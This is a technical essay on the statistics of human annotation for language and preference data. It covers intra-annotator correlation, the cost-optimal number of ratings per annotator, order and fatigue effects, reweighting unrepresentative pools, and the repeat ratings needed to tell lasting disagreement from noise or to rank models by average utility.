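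One annotator who supplies a large share of the ratings can undo the benefit of a large pool. If that share is s, the annotator term is at least s²σ_A², the same as for a pool of 1/s² people who each supply equally many ratings. At s = 24%, the pool is equivalent to at most about 17 such people, however many take part. A limit on ratings per person prevents this with little drawback.

Overlap also affects error bars. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Resampling single ratings treats them as independent and understates the annotator term by a factor of about w. Owen's alternative draws annotators and items separately, then keeps the ratings that the drawn annotators gave to the drawn items. This method counts the residual about three times, which overstates the variance only slightly when w is large but can make the error bars far too wide when each annotator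 gives only two ratings. For a fixed set of items, it is simpler to draw annotators and keep all their ratings.

### How large is ρ?

Published values of ρ for annotation data are scarce, but several papers report variance shares from which it follows.

For *iNews*, Hu and Collier (2025) had 291 people in the UK rate about 50 news posts each. The post explained 13.1% of the variance in ratings of arousal, the strength of the emotion a post provoked, and the post and the annotator together explained 31.7%. That makes ρ about 0.21. The roughly 15,000 ratings therefore estimate the average arousal over all the posts about as precisely as 1,270 independent ratings would.

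In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* by Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), 252 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations. The paper's statistical model assumes that each annotator forms a continuous impression of how unsafe a conversation is, then reports it as safe, unsure or unsafe. On that hidden scale, ρ is about 0.42. For a binary choice between safe and unsafe, it is lower, about 0.27 on conversations that split people evenly and less on clearer ones.

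Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, asked how well emojis chosen by language models captured the emotion of a sentence. Differences between annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variance in ratings and differences between sentences for 7.3%, so ρ is about 0.31. The study had only three annotators, whose average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35 on a five-point scale, so a fourth could change the estimate of ρ a great deal.

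Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected ratings of 200 conversations about films on 18 questions. One measure of reliability, the share of all rating variance that comes from the conversations, was zero for 17 of the questions. They attribute this to differences between strict and lenient annotators, which could suggest a very large ρ. But under a second model in the same paper, this share is 0.12 to 0.30, and the two models should roughly agree because annotators received random conversations. The zeros are more likely to come from a failure to fit the first model than from a very large ρ.

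These examples suggest that 0.1 is a fairly low value of ρ for subjective questions, and that 0.2 to 0.3 is common. A pilot study can estimate ρ for a new task.

### When each new annotator costs money

At a fixed number of ratings, the formula always favors more people. But a new annotator has to read the instructions, practice, answer background questions and pass quality checks, and the study pays for all of this before the first useful rating. Let c1 be the cost of each annotator and c2 the cost of each rating, so that the total cost is A(c1 + c2R). Multiplying this by the variance of the average gives

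σ² × [c1ρ + c2(1 − ρ) + c1(1 − ρ)/R + c2ρR].

Only the last two terms depend on R. The first of them falls as R rises, because fewer people need to be recruited, and the other grows because the ratings overlap more. Their sum is smallest when

R = √((c1/c2) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

With $4 per annotator, $0.10 per rating and ρ = 0.1, the best R is √(40 × 9), or about 19. A budget of $1,000 then buys the following:

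| Ratings each (R) | Annotators | Ratings | Effective number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 238 | 476 | 433 |
| 5 | 222 | 1,110 | 793 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 1,053 |
| 19 | 169 | 3,211 | 1,147 |
| 40 | 125 | 5,000 | 1,020 |
| 100 | 71 | 7,100 | 651 |

Any R from 10 to 40 ratings per annotator gives an effective number within about 11% of the best, so a rough guess at ρ is good enough. At these prices the best R is about 28 for ρ = 0.05, 13 for ρ = 0.2 and 10 for ρ = 0.3. If the items are also a sample, with one rating each, every extra rating adds a new item. With the variance shares from the platform example, this raises the best R only from 19 to 21.

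The cost ratio matters as much as ρ. Müller and colleagues paid £3.75 for a batch of ten conversations, one of which was a planted bad one to catch careless annotators. If that were the only fixed cost, adding an annotator would cost as much as one rating, and at ρ = 0.1 the best R would be 3. D3CODE used five attention checks per person, which would raise the best R to about 7. Instructions, background questions and slow work at the start raise it further. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that annotation times fell over roughly the first 25 tweets, so a study that stops at 19 tweets per person collects all its ratings during this slow phase.

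All of this concerns an average over items. Learning about individual annotators requires more ratings from each, although shrinking individual estimates towards the group average reduces the number needed.

### Fatigue, drift and order effects

The formula assumes that an annotator's hundredth rating is as good as their tenth. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches and measured how many times in a row each gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, with a clear trend for two of the three. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the batches where those two began to give the same label five or more times in a row more often.

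Longer runs fit fatigue, but they can have another cause. With three equally common labels in random order, the average run is 1.5 by chance. If one label's share rises to 60% and the others fall to 20% each, the average rises to 1.8. Runs could therefore show the same rise without anyone getting tired if later batches contain more one-sided texts. To separate fatigue from this effect, a study could give each annotator the items in a different random order, so that position in the sequence no longer depends on the texts.

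An annotator's standards can also shift between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators labelled two batches of examples as annoying or not. On items from 2026 papers, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, so gradual fatigue is an unlikely explanation. The annotators labelled the second batch on a different day, after the analysis of the first, which may have changed what they noticed.

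Random order doesn't remove such a shift, but it spreads the shift evenly over all kinds of items. The shift then distorts a comparison between older and newer papers much less than it distorts the overall rate. With many annotators, independent shifts in individual standards also average out, whereas with only two, one person's change of mood can visibly move the result.

Some order effects act on all annotators and don't average out. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment by Beck and colleagues that asked whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. With both questions on one screen, annotators found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. Under another arrangement of the same questions, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. Adding annotators who all see the same arrangement would make the estimates more precise but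 wouldn't remove the effect. Varying the arrangement at random between annotators at least makes the size of the effect measurable.

### Models that learn the annotators

If the same few people label a whole training set, the model also learns their shared tendencies, and having them label more items doesn't correct this. If they also label the test set, the model looks better than it is.

An early demonstration is *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which trained the language model BERT to answer language questions from three datasets written by crowd workers. In one experiment, adding the writer's identifier to each question raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on the third dataset, CommonsenseQA, was smaller than its uncertainty (53.6% to 55.3%).

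The model could often recognize the busiest writers from the text alone. On OpenBookQA, one person had written 24% of the questions, and the model identified that person's work with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Geva and colleagues then tested on writers absent from the training data. For five groups of less active writers on OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. The other two datasets gave mixed results.

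Geva and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar writers had simply written harder questions. They used the questions of each of the five busiest writers in turn as the test set, then moved 10% to 30% of them into the training set while keeping its size constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, which would not be expected if they were just hard. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples, with the work less concentrated among a few writers.

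These annotators wrote the questions, and a model can pick up far more from a person's writing style than from their ratings. Someone who only labels other people's comments doesn't affect the text. The effect on a toxicity model should therefore be smaller, and it would be a threshold that suits the pool's particular members. Geva and colleagues suggest using different annotators for training and test data. This remedy applies to both cases, but it is impossible when the same five people rate everything.

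### Training and careless annotators

Several ratings from the same person help show whether that person is paying attention. A careless annotator might click "not toxic" every time. A typical careful annotator who finds 30% of comments toxic would also give two "not toxic" answers in a row 49% of the time, ten in a row 3% of the time and twenty in a row less than 0.1% of the time. Two ratings per person are therefore too few to tell careless annotators from careful ones. Even twenty ratings are less conclusive than this calculation implies, because some careful annotators find far fewer comments toxic than average.

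Test items with an obvious answer work better. Suppose a careful annotator gets 95% of two-option test items right and someone clicking at random gets 50%. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, 99% of careful annotators and 5% of random clickers pass. If it is two out of two, 90% and 25% pass. But ten test items are expensive when each annotator gives only two useful ratings. If those ten items are an annotator's only fixed cost and each costs as much as an ordinary rating, c1/c2 is 10, and at ρ = 0.1 the best R is between 9 and 10.

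Müller and colleagues removed 7 of 124 submissions by combining attention checks, the planted conversation and completion times. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues checked each suspicious pattern by hand and removed 31 annotators who disagreed with others unusually often, kept giving the same answer or took an odd amount of time. The remaining annotators had rated an average of about 400 conversations each, and this kind of inspection is impossible when each person gives only a handful of ratings.

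Careless annotators matter more as a study gets larger, because recruiting more people in the same way reduces sampling error but not the bias that careless annotators introduce. If 10% of the pool clicks at random and the true rate is 30%, the expected result is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 50% = 32%, a bias of 2 percentage points. That equals the standard error of about 525 independent ratings, so beyond that size, screening improves accuracy more than further recruitment does.

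Training also adds to the fixed cost. A task with a long policy document, or one that requires medical knowledge, has a high c1 and so a high optimal R. The formula includes only the cost of training, but training also improves the ratings, which is a further reason to keep trained annotators for longer.

### A larger pool of the wrong people

The variance formula describes how far a study's result tends to fall from the average of the population its annotators come from. If they all come from one crowdsourcing site, a larger pool gives a more precise estimate of what that site's users think.

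Eckman, Ma and colleagues studied the effect on models in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025). They simulated a population in which half the people are less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and half are more likely. If a share p of real annotators had called a tweet offensive, the tolerant half did so with probability p − β and the sensitive half with probability p + β, within the limits of 0 and 1. They varied β from 0.05 to 0.30 and built four sets of ratings for 3,000 tweets:

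| Dataset | Tolerant ratings per tweet | Sensitive ratings per tweet | Expected error in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Unbalanced, 9 ratings | 6 | 3 | −β/3 |
| Unbalanced, 12 ratings | 9 | 3 | −β/2 |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each used twice | 0 |

The last column follows from the mix of ratings, as long as p isn't near 0 or 1. The unbalanced set with 12 ratings has more data than the one with 9 but is further from the truth. With 90 tolerant and 30 sensitive ratings per tweet, the expected error would still be β/2.

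Eckman and colleagues trained a language model, RoBERTa, on each set and measured the average gap between its predicted probability and the true share. For offensive language, the gap grew with β under both unbalanced sets and stayed flat under the representative one. F1 scores, which depend only on the yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed between the four sets, so a team that tracks only such scores could miss the growing gap.

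The adjusted set shows their remedy, PAIR, which gives each group a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. The weights here are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for the tolerant group and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for the sensitive one. In whole numbers, these become 1 and 2, so the method copies each rating from the sensitive group once. For offensive language, this reduced the model's error to about the level of the representative set. However, the copies add no new information. The 12 adjusted ratings are as precise as 8 independent ones, slightly fewer than the original 9, by the usual formula for weighted samples, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights) = 144/18 = 8.

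For hate speech, which was rarer, the results were unstable and the adjustment brought no clear gain. However, the adjustment seemed to help with both kinds of label on the tweets that annotators disagreed about most.

The simulation is a favorable test of weighting, because the groups are known and explain all the systematic differences between people. In practice, researchers can weight only by traits they have recorded and whose shares in the population they know. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) examined ten datasets of subjective ratings and found that annotators' recorded traits explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance. Hu and Collier reached 15.2% with 47 variables, including personality and trust in particular news outlets. Part of that 15.2% is chance, since 47 irrelevant variables would explain about 16% of the differences among 291 people. A census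 also gives the age and education of a population but not its emotional reactivity. If people who sign up for annotation work are unusual in ways that nobody measured, weighting won't remove that part of the bias.

It is better to recruit a balanced pool from the start, as Hu and Collier did with quotas for gender, age, political leaning and region. This is easier with a large pool, because small groups then contain more than a few people. Ten of the 252 annotators in the chatbot safety study were Indigenous. Homan and colleagues estimate that they were more likely than White annotators to report a problem, with an odds ratio of 2.27, but the 95% interval runs from 1.24 to 4.23. Asking the same ten people about more conversations would hardly narrow that interval.

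## Telling lasting disagreement from noise with one, two or three ratings per annotator

Suppose half of a platform's annotators call a comment toxic and half don't. They may all be unsure, so that many would answer differently tomorrow, or they may form two camps, each certain of its answer. The platform might clarify its guidelines in the first case and offer personal filters in the second. If each annotator has rated the comment only once, the ratings can't distinguish the two cases, and recruiting more annotators doesn't help.

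### Why one rating each is not enough

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for comparisons between two AI responses, and the argument carries over to any question with two answers. Let pᵢ be the probability that annotator i says "toxic" on a given occasion. A randomly chosen annotator then says "toxic" with a probability equal to the average of all the pᵢ. Ratings from different annotators are independent, so the dataset behaves like repeated flips of a single coin with that bias, and two populations with the same average produce any given dataset equally often. Any test for telling the undecided population from the two camps will therefore be wrong at least half the time for one of them, even with a million annotators.

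If "toxic" is scored as +1 and "not toxic" as −1, an annotator i who says "toxic" with probability pᵢ has a long-run average answer of mᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. Saravanan and colleagues write μ for the population average of mᵢ and τ for its variance, which is the persistent disagreement about the item. One rating per annotator determines μ but is compatible with any τ from 0 to 1 − μ². That range is 0 to 1 for an even split and 0 to 0.84 for a 70–30 split, where μ is 0.4. In the 70–30 case, τ = 0 means that every annotator says "toxic" on 70% of occasions, while τ = 0.84 means that 70% of annotators always say it and 30% never do.

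A forced choice can also hide people who have no view. If they pick an answer at random, they produce an even split too.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result for training language models on human preferences. They assume that each type of user has a reward function, which scores how good a response is for that type. The preference variance is how much the difference in reward between two responses varies across types. They prove that without information about who gave which rating, no M-estimator can estimate this variance consistently, that is, with an error that vanishes as the data grow. An M-estimator is a method that minimizes an average loss over data points, which covers most of machine learning. The proof doesn't rule out other methods, but Saravanan and colleagues' argument rules them out for two-answer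 ratings of a single item.

### What a second rating of the same item adds

Now ask each annotator about the same comment twice, and suppose for the moment that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. Annotator i gives two different answers with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which equals (1 − mᵢ²)/2. The population average of mᵢ² is μ² + τ, so the rate of disagreement within annotators is

(1 − μ² − τ) / 2.

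Two ratings from different annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Subtracting one rate from the other leaves

disagreement between annotators − disagreement within annotators = τ/2.

If two different annotators disagree 50% of the time and the same annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer 10% of the time, the difference is 0.4 and τ is 0.8, out of a possible 1. Two equal camps whose members give their camp's answer about 95% of the time would produce these figures. On a comment that splits 70–30, different annotators disagree 42% of the time. If annotators still disagreed with their own earlier answers 10% of the time, τ would be 0.64, out of a possible 0.84.

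Estimating τ doesn't require a huge pool of annotators. If other ratings have already established that μ is zero, repeat ratings from n annotators give τ a standard error of √((1 − τ²)/n). With 100 annotators, this is 0.06 when τ is 0.8 and 0.10 when τ is 0, which is easily small enough to distinguish two camps from general indecision. Measuring small differences in τ between individual comments would take far more annotators.

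Shirali and colleagues use the same idea to get around their impossibility result. Let J₁ be the chance that a user prefers response B on both of two occasions, and J₂ the chance that they prefer B on the first and A on the second. Then J₁ + J₂ is the overall share of votes for B, and J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of users' probabilities of choosing B, which is τ/4 in the notation of Saravanan and colleagues. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the curve that links rewards to choices gives the approximate variance of rewards.

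#### People with no view

Repeated ratings don't distinguish people who waver between two real opinions from people who have no opinion and pick at random, because both groups contradict themselves half the time. An "unsure" or "tie" option measures the second group directly, but it can't show whether the remaining answers would persist. In the example with rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the repeats do show that at most 20% of the answers can be random picks by people with no opinion.

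Saravanan and colleagues simulated items that called for three different responses: treating the disagreement as noise, personalizing, or asking a further question because many people had no view. They gave all three kinds of item the same mix of average answers. A rule that used only single ratings did little better than chance, even with 512 ratings per item. Adding repeat ratings made it possible to identify the items that called for personalization, and adding an "unsure" option did the same for those that called for a further question. Sorting all three kinds required both. Because the simulations follow the assumptions of the proofs, they check the mathematics but don't test how real annotators behave.

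One of those assumptions is that people without a view are equally likely to pick either answer. Someone who always picks the response on the left when undecided would look perfectly consistent, and the formula would count this habit as persistent disagreement. Reversing the order of the responses for the second rating exposes the habit.

In real data, many annotators seem to have a definite view. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let annotators choose more than one label when deciding whether one statement follows from another. They chose a single label in 83% of responses, and much of the variation came from differences between people. This is evidence that annotators were not generally undecided on that task, but a person who confidently picks one label can still pick a different one a month later.

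### Are the two answers independent?

The formula for τ fails if annotators remember their earlier answers. Suppose everyone is undecided about an evenly split comment, so two fresh answers would differ half the time. If 80% of annotators remember and repeat their first answer and the other 20% answer afresh, the observed disagreement within annotators is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The disagreement rates are then the same as in the example above, so the formula again gives a τ of 0.8, though the true value is zero.

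Saravanan and colleagues explicitly assume independence but don't test it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), a theoretical study of preference data, doesn't assume independence. It allows a user's answers to a repeated comparison to be perfectly correlated, in which case a repeat adds nothing to the first answer.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes the usual way to measure consistency, which is to give annotators some of the same items again after a delay. This takes time and money. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did it with pairs of AI responses rated on five-point scales. Annotators saw the repeats after a substantial delay and with the two responses in reverse order, so memory and a preference for one side are less likely explanations of consistency. Ratings changed by an average of 0.33,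 0.25 and 0.21 points on three scales. If annotators gave whole-number ratings, at most about a third, a quarter and a fifth of them changed. These small changes suggest that ratings persist, although ratings clustered near one end of a scale would also change little. Annotators agreed with each other much less about the meaning of the responses (a rank correlation of 0.445) than about their form (0.688). However, τ can't be calculated by subtraction here, because a correlation and an average change are on different scales.

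Other annotators are less consistent. Abercrombie and colleagues found 25% inconsistency, which would imply a τ of 0.5 on an evenly split two-label item, so half of the disagreement on that item would be persistent.

A long delay between ratings reduces the effect of memory but gives the annotator more time to change. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared each annotator's labels for the same texts before and after the main task. Any difference between the two rounds mixes response noise with whatever the annotators learned in between. If learning brings annotators closer to agreement, τ also differs between the rounds.

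When an annotator labels the same items again later, the changes can also depend on each other. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the role of each, then did it again months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. Both readings went through much the same sequence of roles, but one step apart. A single decision about where to start the sequence can change many labels at once, so counting each change as separate noise would exaggerate how much the expert wavered. The study covers only one expert and an unusual task, but any set of labels that depend on each other could show the same effect.

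Randomly varying the delay between ratings would help separate these explanations. If memory is the main problem, annotators' disagreement with themselves should rise as they forget their first answers and then level off. It should keep rising if their standards are changing.

### Two ratings of different items

Few people remember an answer they have never given, so it is tempting to ask about a different comment instead. That measures something else. Here are three invented populations in which every comment splits evenly:

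| Population | Same answer to one comment twice | Same answer to two different comments |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides at random each time | 50% | 50% |
| Everyone has fixed views, with different camps on each comment | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone has fixed views, with the same two camps on every comment | 100% | 100% |

Having annotators rate the same comment more than once separates random answers from fixed views. Ratings of two different comments show whether the same people dissent on both, but they can't distinguish random answers from fixed views that are unrelated from one comment to the other.

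When the same people do dissent on both comments, however, one rating of each can establish lasting disagreement. Suppose two comments each split evenly, with 45% of annotators calling both toxic and 45% calling neither toxic. If the answers were unrelated, only 25% would call both toxic, so the covariance is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. Independent noise can't produce a covariance, so annotators must differ in lasting ways. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a probability can't exceed 0.5. The annotators' probabilities of saying "toxic" must therefore have a standard deviation of at least 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.4 on each comment, which makes τ at least 0.64.

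The same covariance can arise without lasting disagreement. Careless annotators who always click the same button produce it, and so does a passing mood that affects both ratings when people give them in one sitting. Even lasting disagreement may not be about values. Saravanan and colleagues point out that two people can differ consistently because they understood the instructions differently.

The covariance between ratings of two comments, averaged over all pairs of comments, measures how much annotators' general tendencies vary. Recovering the full distribution of those tendencies requires more than two ratings per annotator.

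#### Learning how a thousand comments relate

With many comments, the covariances between their ratings show which comments divide people in the same way. A joke about religion and an insult to a priest might offend the same annotators, while swearing offends others. Cao, Liang and Valiant (2023), in *One-sided Matrix Completion from Two Observations Per Row*, show that two ratings per annotator are enough to estimate these covariances, even though two ratings reveal very little about any one annotator.

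The ratings can be arranged in a table with one row per annotator and one column per comment. Cao and colleagues assume that a small number r of attributes explains all the ratings. Each comment has an amount of each attribute, such as swearing, mockery of religion or political content, and each annotator has a sensitivity to each attribute. An annotator's rating of a comment is the sum, across attributes, of the amount times the sensitivity.

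Each annotator rates two comments drawn at random. The product of the two ratings is a very noisy estimate of the average product for that pair across the whole population, and subtracting the product of the two comments' average ratings gives an estimate of their covariance. Many pairs have no annotator in common. Because a few attributes explain everything, the known average products constrain the missing ones, and the method fills the gaps with the simplest pattern that fits.

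The number of annotators needed grows roughly as r² × d × log d for d comments and r attributes. With 1,000 comments and three attributes, that is about 62,000 annotators, multiplied by a constant the theory doesn't specify. That many annotators would give direct evidence on at most an eighth of the 499,500 pairs of comments. Each annotator does little work, but the design is still expensive because each comment would receive about 124 ratings.

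Individual annotators' sensitivities can't be determined, because each annotator has three unknown sensitivities but has given only two ratings, and two equations can't determine three unknowns. Each extra annotator adds two equations but also three more unknowns.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on genetic data with 1.5 million variants as rows and 250 people as columns. The variants correspond to annotators here and the people to comments. With only ten observations per variant, the method grouped the people by ancestry much as it would be done from the complete data, while a standard method for filling in the whole table failed.

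Recovery depends on assigning comments to annotators at random, and annotators who pick their own comments or skip unpleasant ones undermine it. A good fit is not evidence of recovery, because for almost any assumed set of comment attributes, one can find sensitivities that fit every annotator's two ratings exactly. The theorem also assumes that each rating is exact. Noise in yes-or-no ratings averages out for pairs of different comments, but the method uses the square of each rating to describe how a comment relates to itself. The square of a 0 or 1 is the same 0 or 1, so the squares only count how many people chose the label. Leaving them out and inferring those values from other comments would recover only the disagreement that comments share, so measuring disagreement specific to one comment still requires repeat ratings by the same annotators.

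The estimator of Shirali and colleagues has a similar gap. They can train it on pairs of different comparisons by the same user, but the formula needs the probability that a user gives the same answer both times they see a comparison. If no user saw the same comparison twice, the model has to extrapolate this probability from answers to different comparisons.

### Three ratings and hidden groups

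A platform might suspect that its annotators fall into two groups, one strict and one lenient, without knowing who belongs to which. Two ratings per annotator can't determine the groups. Suppose that half the annotators call each comment toxic with probability 0.7 and half with probability 0.3. Or suppose instead that 20% do so with probability 0.9 and 80% with probability 0.4. In both populations, 29% of annotators call both of two comments toxic, 29% call neither toxic and 42% call exactly one toxic. A third comment separates them:

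| Answers to three comments | Groups of 50% and 50% | Groups of 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| All three toxic | 18.5% | 19.7% |
| Exactly two toxic | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Exactly one toxic | 31.5% | 35.1% |
| None toxic | 18.5% | 17.3% |

The differences are small but not zero, so a large enough pool can detect them. Doing so at two standard errors would take about 400 annotators.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, use a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to give general conditions for identifying groups. For items with two possible answers, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 ratings per annotator are enough to identify r groups, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three ratings for two groups, five for three or four, and seven for five to eight. Items with more possible answers carry more information, so three ratings are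 enough for three groups when each item has three possible answers.

Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies isn't a reliable way to tell whether the data can identify the groups. With three groups and four two-answer items, there are 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, but Allman and colleagues cite an analysis by Goodman showing that infinitely many different sets of groups fit the frequencies equally well.

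One condition for this result is that everyone rates the same items, or at least that enough people share each set of three. With 1,000 comments there are 166 million possible sets of three, so assigning them at random would leave almost every set with at most one annotator. Having every annotator rate the same small set of comments avoids this.

The number of groups must also be known in advance, and within a group, knowing one of an annotator's answers must not help predict the next. The second condition is the least plausible. If strictness varies smoothly from person to person, some members of any group are stricter than others, so each member's answers are related to one another. A two-group model may still fit three ratings per annotator well while describing two groups that don't exist.

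The theorem holds for almost all populations. One exception is when the two groups react identically to the third comment. That comment then can't help tell the groups apart, so each annotator has in effect given only two ratings. Comments on which everyone agrees are therefore a poor choice for finding groups.

Even when all the conditions hold, the ratings identify the groups much better than they identify who belongs to each one. In the population with equal groups, an annotator who calls two of the three comments toxic has only a 70% probability of belonging to the strict group. Predicting how a particular annotator will rate the next comment requires more ratings from that annotator.

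#### Ranking three responses

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies hidden differences between people who compare AI responses. In its setting, choices between two responses aren't enough to identify these differences, but rankings of three responses can be enough.

In one invented population, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, all six possible rankings are equally common. If each person compares only one pair, the two populations look the same, because every pair splits 50–50 in both. Full rankings distinguish them, because B never comes first in the first population but comes first for a third of people in the second.

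A ranking links several judgements by the same person, much as three separate ratings do, but it doesn't replace asking that person again. Six equally common rankings could come from six groups with firm preferences or from people who rank at random.

### Ranking models by average utility

A majority vote can favor the model with the lower average utility, or benefit to users, because it doesn't record how strongly each voter feels. In theory, how a person's votes vary from one occasion to the next can indicate how strong their preferences are.

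The standard link between utility and votes is the Bradley–Terry model. A user who gets utility u(A) from model A and u(B) from model B votes for A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

The constant β sets how reliably people vote for the model that benefits them more. Under this formula, people often vote against a weak preference but rarely against a strong one.

Suppose β = 5, utilities range from 0 to 1, and about 20% of users get a utility of 1 from A and nothing from B, while the other 80% get nothing from A and 0.1 from B. Average utility is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B. The minority votes for A 99% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, so A and B tie exactly. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their votes only four times as far from 50%, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

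Gölz and colleagues extend this case to many models, all of which are like B except for one. Every pair of models ties. If each user votes once, the data are the same whichever model is the valuable one, so no method can do better than guess, even with infinitely many users. They measure the damage by distortion, the best possible average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves. With one comparison per user and many models, no method can guarantee a distortion below

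(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5.

More votes per user make better methods possible, but only if those methods take into account which votes came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that the same limit still applies to any method that rarely picks a model beaten by every other model. This includes the method behind Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, which pools all the votes regardless of who cast them.

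#### Why the number of repeats grows

In the example with A and B, asking each user for a second vote doesn't break the tie. Swapping the two models would change each user's p to 1 − p, but the average would still be one half and the variance would stay the same. We can learn only the average and variance of p from two votes per user. A third vote helps because about 24% of users would choose A all three times, while only 19% would choose B every time.

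If each user votes d times independently on the same comparison, the votes reveal the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. But a user's utility difference is log(p/(1 − p))/β, which isn't a sum of finitely many powers of p. Aiyer and Shao use this to prove a lower bound on the number of repeats needed, by constructing two populations that have the same averages up to p^d but opposite rankings of the two models. The largest gap in average utility that d votes per user can miss in this way shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the number of repeats needed to detect a gap grows in proportion to log(1/gap).

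The obvious method can fall short of that limit. It estimates each user's utility difference, caps it at the largest value the model allows and averages over users. For users whose true difference is at the cap, the estimate can be too low but never too high. This creates a bias of about 1/√d however many users take part, so the method can need a number of repeats proportional to 1/gap².

Better methods use the identity

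log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ) / k,

where k runs from 1 upwards. The term pᵏ is the chance that A wins the first k votes, so the user's opening streak gives an unbiased estimate of it. Stopping the sum after d terms leaves an error that shrinks exponentially with d.

The number of repeats this requires in practice depends heavily on β. The proof keeps the leftover error below an eighth of the gap. At β = 1, its bound requires 12 repeats for a gap of 0.1, 18 for 0.01 and 24 for 0.001, so a gap ten times smaller requires only six more votes per user. At β = 5, the bound requires about 380 repeats for a gap of 0.1. A user who chooses A 99.3% of the time reveals the strength of that preference only through rare exceptions, which take many votes to observe.

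These figures are maximums. Aiyer and Shao also propose a method that draws a random number of repeats for each user and gives longer series more weight to compensate for their rarity. In simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task, though a few users still have to answer many times. The method also still needs a large pool, because the number of users and tasks in the guarantee grows as 1/gap².

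The weak point is again the assumption that repeated votes are independent. The theory assumes that people contradict themselves more often when they care less, but someone who sees the same two responses for the twelfth time will probably repeat their earlier answer. Generating new responses from the same two models to the same prompt would make memory less of a problem. But a user's votes would then also vary with the quality of the particular responses, and that variation would be counted as a weak preference.

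## Estimating how individual tendencies are spread across a population

A platform may also want to know how individual tendencies are distributed among its users, where a user's tendency is their chance of calling a random comment toxic. Perhaps a tenth of users would call most comments toxic and a third would object to almost none, or perhaps nearly everyone is close to the average. The platform can estimate this distribution by giving each annotator R comments drawn at random and counting how many they call toxic.

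### How much one annotator's average reveals

Someone who calls three of five random comments toxic has an average of 0.6, but their tendency could easily be 0.4 or 0.8. The reliability of such averages is the share of the variance between them that comes from real differences between annotators. If σ_A² is the variance of the tendencies and σ_E² the variance of the noise in one rating, the reliability is

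σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_E²/R) = Rρ / (1 + (R − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the intra-annotator correlation. At ρ = 0.1, this is 0.36 with five ratings, 0.69 with 20 and 0.92 with 100. The denominator is the design effect. When one person's ratings resemble each other, they add little to a population average but reveal more about that person.

Strictly, ρ excludes differences between items. If every annotator sees different comments, some get harsher comments by chance, which adds noise unless the analyst corrects for it. In the earlier platform example, where comments account for 20% of the variance, this noise lowers the reliability of 20 ratings from 0.69 to 0.63. In the examples below, ρ is a share of all the rating variance, so this chance variation already counts as noise.

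Shrinkage moves each person's average towards the group average:

estimate = group average + reliability × (own average − group average).

*The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026), which studies trials of educational programs at many sites, shows why reliability is the right weight when both the true effects and the noise follow normal distributions. For yes-or-no ratings, it is the best weight if the estimate must be a weighted average of the annotator's own average and the group's. If the group average is 0.3, an annotator who averages 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.41 after five ratings, 0.51 after 20 and 0.58 after 100.

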